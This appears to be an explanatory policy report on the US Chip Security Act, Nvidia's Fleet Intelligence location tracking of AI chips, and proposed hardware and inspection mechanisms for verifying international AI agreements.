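The bill resembles earlier proposals by CNAS and IAPS researchers, but this does not show that they inspired it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traces the bill to concerns in its own report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026). Grunewald and Fist describe the bill in one sentence, without endorsing or opposing it. CNAS states in the same paper that it takes no institutional positions on policy and does not lobby. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked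 to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill.

The bill became less strict as it moved through the House. By July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to location signals. An amendment in August extended the deadline to a year. Its opening findings also presented tracking as a way to send partner countries larger shipments with less paperwork (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

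The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. Huizenga cited the plan in support of the Chip Security Act when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures as candidates for inclusion. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders agreed to include them, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3. The leaders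 had not released the final text as of December 4. The act is close to becoming law, but both chambers must still pass the defense bill and the president must sign it.

The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the House defense bill. The final wording may differ. Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to study the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue final ones. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the final rules would be due at the end of 2027.

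Commerce could choose among several kinds of check, and could require different ones in different regions:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from a US-based company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
- timed signals between the chip and a landmark server
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern

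The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This is essentially the registry that CNAS and IAPS had proposed, although the text permits but does not require it. The same is true of the rule that companies tell BIS when a chip fails its check.

Huizenga's text includes tracking but not the operating license. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This is weaker than the prohibition in the earlier draft that CSIS described.

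How much the law achieves will depend on which checks Commerce chooses. If it relies on audits, it will be using the method that Grunewald and Fist consider easiest to fool. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. The Malaysian case supports this point. Attestation makes more sense for a large US cloud company that runs its own data center abroad, and the bill requires such a company to keep continuous control of the chips. The bill also orders Commerce to reassess the checks after two years and lets it require stronger ones later.

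### Objections from industry and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the remark.

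Foster has an interest in the bill's passage, but other evidence also suggests the checks are feasible. A small team had already run the exchange on an H100, and Nvidia now uses signal delays in its own tracking product. The checks are still "untested" against a smuggler who tries to defeat them. Smaller chip designers may also find the checks harder to build than Nvidia does.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips, including those of US allies. Grunewald and Fist argue that a delay check gives the designer no access to other data and reveals only the chip's rough location, and only when its owner chooses to take part. Their argument addresses concerns about spying better than concerns about bugs, since any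 new firmware can contain errors. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security, and it orders the department to prioritize reducing such risks when it considers stronger checks. Audits and attestations avoid the problem because they add no code to the chip.

The industry also has reason to fear losing foreign customers to suppliers whose chips Washington does not track. To address this, the June text would have Commerce advise Congress on whether to relax export rules for chips that have the checks, which could make tracked chips easier to buy. Commerce would also assess foreign competition every year and could waive the requirements in some cases. Companies could not count on a waiver, because Commerce would have to find that the requirements placed an undue burden on US companies, that the checks conflict with national security,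 and that its existing powers had failed to deal with foreign competition. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification before waiving them.

Beijing objects to the whole effort. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). When Beijing complained about the H20 in 2025, Nvidia denied any back door, but Chinese officials had objected to tracking as well as secrecy. A tracking requirement that Congress debates in public and customers know about is not a hidden back door, and neither is software that a data center knowingly installs, but this openness addresses only the objection to secrecy.

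### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. The company will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. The stated purpose is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

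The software uses telemetry (data from the servers about their own operation) and network signal delays to assess whether chips are at their authorized locations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must join the monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

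This is the largest known use of signal delay to check where AI chips are, and it comes close to what Grunewald and Fist asked chip designers to do. It still covers a small share of Nvidia's chips. For comparison, the company reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, all legally.

The requirement also addresses only part of the smuggling that Grunewald and Fist modeled. It applies to cloud companies, which carry out the bulk diversion in their model. But they thought the main route in 2024 was much more likely to be shell companies buying through resellers, and a shell company has no reason to seek partner status or install the software. A dishonest cloud company could leave the software off the chips it planned to sell. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the chips reporting through the software with those it knows the company bought, which again requires a registry.

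How much the software helps BIS depends on who sees the readings. If only Nvidia sees them, the government must rely on the company to report suspicious gaps in its own customers' records, even when doing so could cost it sales. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could require Nvidia to supply the information for the government's record. Who sees the readings also matters to cloud customers, because telemetry from a rented server may reveal something about how they use it. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, therefore advises tenants to settle certain questions about the service.

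### Customers who never touch the chip

A location check cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia. Better tracking also makes renting more attractive to companies that might otherwise have bought smuggled chips.

The proposals only partly address this. Grunewald and Fist's reporting rule covers changes of ownership and location, but its definition of an ownership change excludes loans and leases. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would study ways to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the checks the text then requires cover only diversion. The optional government record would list each chip's "current end-user", which the text does not define. The term could mean the cloud company that runs the chip or the customer who rents it.

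Commerce has begun to regulate rentals separately, with new rules on remote access to GPU servers that apply to countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Martin reports that Nvidia plans to implement the rules worldwide. Enforcement depends on cloud companies identifying their customers and the customers' owners, but a customer can hide behind a shell company as easily as a chip buyer can.

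## The argument that chip mechanisms prepare for international agreements

Researchers at CNAS and IAPS have argued that mechanisms designed for export controls could later be used to verify compliance with an international agreement on AI. An export control is a rule that one government sets for others, but an agreement would bind the United States too, and each party would want evidence that the others were complying. The weight the researchers give this argument varies greatly between publications.

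### What the two groups have written about agreements

"Secure, Governable Chips", by Aarne, Fist and Withers, treats export controls as the first use for on-chip mechanisms and lists enforcing future agreements among "later applications". They argue that the mechanisms could make more agreements possible, because governments could verify promises about large training runs instead of taking them on trust. According to CNAS, the mechanisms "need not be used immediately" once the most powerful chips have them, and governments could start using them when a new threat appeared.

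In a Wired article, Knight (2024), *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Fist compared the idea to nuclear arms control, where a network of seismometers detects underground tests and so underpins the treaties that limit them. The comparison supports building instruments early. However, the shock from a nuclear test crosses borders, so other countries can record it without the tester's help, while a chip's evidence comes from a device owned by the party suspected of cheating. Even with good detection, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

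The IAPS location paper by Brass and Aarne mentions treaty verification only as one hard case. IAPS's Compute Policy team, where Aarne is research lead, currently lists export control enforcement, hardware-enabled mechanisms, and information and supply chain security as its focus areas, but not treaty work (IAPS). Aarne has gone much further with outside researchers. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a device meant from the start for agreements between states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a report commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say that the device's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. IAPS also lists among its research *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford University, whose authors include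 Aarne and Janet Egan of CNAS.

CNAS publications are similarly mixed. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) makes nine recommendations for managing AI risks, none of them about chip mechanisms or treaty verification. Yet in a June 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Egan and Fist argued for building verification technology before governments agree on what to verify. Fist had by then moved to the Institute for Progress, another think tank. The treaty argument comes more from a few researchers, above all Aarne, than from CNAS or IAPS as institutions.

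### Compute accounting

Many proposed agreements would restrict very large training runs, whose size one can express as a number of operations. Compute accounting means estimating or proving how much computation a set of chips has done or could do. The basic calculation is:

C = N × R × U × T

Here C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, R the most operations each chip can do per second, U the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice, and T the time in seconds.

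Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but 10,000 chips were missing from the count. If each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and ran at 40 percent utilization, together they would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would reach 10²⁶ in 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, so their owner could break the limit within a year while every declared data center passed inspection.

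Compute accounting depends on chip tracking. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that inspectors first locate the chips, then exclude sites that could not support a large training run, and finally examine activity at the remaining sites. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites.

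The count has to be very accurate. Fist estimates that there are about 20 million AI chips in the world, so 10,000 chips are one in every 2,000. Fist estimates that about 10,000 random inspections a year would give 90 percent confidence that the chips are where they should be, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 nuclear inspections a year. If each inspection covers one chip, 10,000 inspections would have a 90 percent chance of exposing a gap of about 4,600 chips, by the sampling formula used earlier for registries.

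That would be enough for a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but lower limits are much harder to check. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 1,000 of the chips in the example would perform that many in 289 days, and finding a gap of 1,000 chips with the same confidence would take about 46,000 inspections.

Sampling also covers only chips on the registry. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Linked together, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in three weeks.

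### Proving what the chips did

Even a complete count of chips would not show that a country was complying. A country with a million registered chips of the kind in the example could reach 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips were training a new model or doing permitted work, such as answering users' questions with an existing one.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data center log its chips' activity, let a verifier check the log, and then show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation. If the owner of 10,000 chips could prove that 90 percent of their chip-hours over 289 days went to permitted work, the remaining 10 percent could have done at most 10²⁵ operations at the same utilization.

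It is difficult to check the log without exposing trade or military secrets. Fist cites a precedent from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States X-rayed rail cars leaving a Soviet missile factory to measure the missiles' diameter. The measurement showed whether the treaty banned the missiles, without revealing the rest of their design.

Petrie and colleagues want a guarantee processor to do something similar for AI. This small security chip sits in the same sealed enclosure as the AI chip, and all data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through it. It can therefore count the operations in a training run and attest that the total is below an agreed limit, without revealing the model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

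Aarne and Petrie distinguish between using the device to verify compliance and using it to enforce compliance. The owner of a device that only verifies can still break the rule or stop reporting, and other governments must then respond with sanctions or other pressure. With enforcement switched on, the chip blocks prohibited computations.

In the 2024 design, several parties can share control of the rules a chip enforces, because its processor accepts new firmware only if enough of them have signed it. If five governments held keys and any four could approve an update, no single government could impose or block a rule. The chip might need an update every three months to keep working, much as an operating license needs renewal. An owner who rejected the new rules could return to a permanently approved basic version of the firmware, which might limit only how many chips can work together.

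Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the device would work, but uncertain how secure it could be. The prototype they were building used ordinary parts, cost under $5,000 a unit, and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Ansari notes that one enclosed processor is easier to protect than security blocks scattered across a chip, but is also a single point of failure, and the published designs do not show how much the processor would slow the AI chip.

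Some critics reject counting and limits altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls treating AI as a class of weapons a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its industrial inputs. It also argues that slowing everyone else down would help China, which is behind in models and hardware.

An agreement need not impose a crude cap on computation, however. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the example of a rule requiring developers, before they deploy a model widely, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Verifiers would still need to find the chips, because a developer could otherwise run an untested model on undeclared ones. Better verification cannot answer the strategic question of whether an agreement would favor China.

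### The case for building before an agreement exists

The first argument for starting early is that new chips take years to come into wide use. According to Fist, chip designers must finalize a design about a year before production, and the new chips would need at least another year to make up most of the world's AI computing capacity. If governments waited for a treaty before ordering a finished design, they could not rely on it for at least two more years.

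This is a good reason to start, but it also limits what new chips can do. Fist reports that many people at leading AI companies expect self-improving systems within 18 months. If they are right, the chips will come too late, and governments will have to combine inspections with today's security features, which Fist calls "extremely brittle". New chip features are most useful if an agreement is needed later than that.

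Another reason to start early is that installed chips are replaced slowly. Fist's minimum of one year is much shorter than the four years cited from "Secure, Governable Chips", but neither figure is an estimate of when the old chips will stop working. A treaty could fail because of 10,000 old chips even if most of the world's capacity had guarantee processors. A registry is therefore more urgent than chip features, because it can include old chips, and their owners become harder to trace with each resale.

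Fist says that Nvidia designs about 90 percent of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of those, and large US cloud companies use around 70 percent. A few firms could therefore put a new feature into most new chips. Ansari warns that this concentration is declining and may last no longer than it would take to develop and deploy the mechanisms. That strengthens the case for acting quickly, provided that China does not respond by developing its own chips faster.

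Egan argues that the technology can be developed before people agree on what to regulate. This is easier for some tools than for others. Amodo, a company that builds verification hardware, explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that some tools can check several kinds of rule while others suit only one, and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. A programmable guarantee processor would reduce the risk of building the wrong tool, but its flexibility makes it harder to secure.

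Someone also has to pay for developing these mechanisms before a treaty creates demand for them. Aarne and Petrie expect export controls to be one of the earliest uses of hardware verification, since customers in restricted countries would like to prove they are following their license terms. Fist's "conditional export controls", like the export market commitments in "Secure, Governable Chips", would make it easier to export chips that have verification features.

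So far, export controls have created demand mainly for tracking. The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence deal with a chip's location, and neither requires proving to a treaty partner what the chip computed. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a mechanism for unilateral export controls need not be trustworthy to other countries. Nvidia could satisfy the Commerce Department with a closed design that Beijing would never accept. Export controls may therefore lead to registries and location checks without creating demand for guarantee processors.

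### Whether rivals could trust the same hardware

A tool that the United States built to deny chips to China is an unpromising basis for an agreement between the two countries. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman describes American control over chips as "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". Leaving the chip features unused until an agreement exists would not remove suspicion, because a foreign buyer would still have to trust whoever could activate them.

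Aarne and Petrie take this distrust seriously and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that experts from rival countries review an open design together or create a new one. If the countries could not cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could make its own guarantee processor. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if the results differed. They think an increase in the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price would be tolerable. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

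Buyers would also need assurance that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000, which would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices. By the same formula, the chance for a batch of 100 is about 10 percent. They also propose monitoring the factory and assigning devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not choose who received the sabotaged ones. These measures are well suited to preventing large-scale cheating but offer less protection against theft of a powerful model, which may require only one compromised device.

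A state is also a much harder opponent than a smuggler. It controls the building, can give specialists years to study the hardware, and may order companies to falsify their records. Egan expects hardware that can resist a state to be well over a year away. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, including on-chip operation counters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in enforcement. Tamper-evident chips may be enough where a treaty gives inspectors access, but inspectors would find the traces only after the tampering, which may be too late if the aim was to steal a model.

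Aarne and Petrie concede that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from making powerful chips without guarantee processors. They propose a registry of factories and chipmaking machines, with random inspections and help from intelligence agencies. Under this proposal, China would have to open its chip industry to foreign inspectors, a much larger concession than letting a chip respond to a timed signal.

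For chips already sold, they propose taking a census based on manufacturers' records and then recalling some chips to add guarantee processors. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. That is plausible for the companies' own data centers, but the manufacturers' records are wrong for smuggled chips.

### Plans that rely less on the chip

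Other researchers would spread the work of verification over people and equipment outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers:

- security features in the AI chip
- network taps that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The sensors, for example, would estimate how much computation a data center had done, and its declared workloads would have to add up to that total. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially.

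Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often replace advanced technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

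In the Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more skeptical of new chip features. They estimate that such features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of chips, and note that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They think equipment outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, because it can be simpler and use older manufacturing methods that both sides can oversee.

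In one design by Harack and colleagues, network equipment makes a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving the AI chips. The fingerprint commits the operator to that data without revealing it. The operator later loads the original data into a neutral data center that both countries have built and secured. Software there confirms that the data matches the fingerprint, checks it against the agreed rules and releases only the result. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown. They rate rules on data center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

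These plans overlap with Aarne's. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips, without waiting for a new chip generation. All the plans still need to account for undeclared chips, so a registry and location checks would be useful however governments chose to verify workloads.

Early trials of the equipment are under way. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that uses network taps and repeats parts of a computation to check what the chips did. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. These trials address the main technical doubt more directly than further design studies would, but Fist estimates that fewer than 50 people work on the engineering.

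Political interest has grown faster. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded with a plan that includes a fully verifiable data center and work to prepare verification measures through the US dialogue with China. Beijing had announced that dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* came out.
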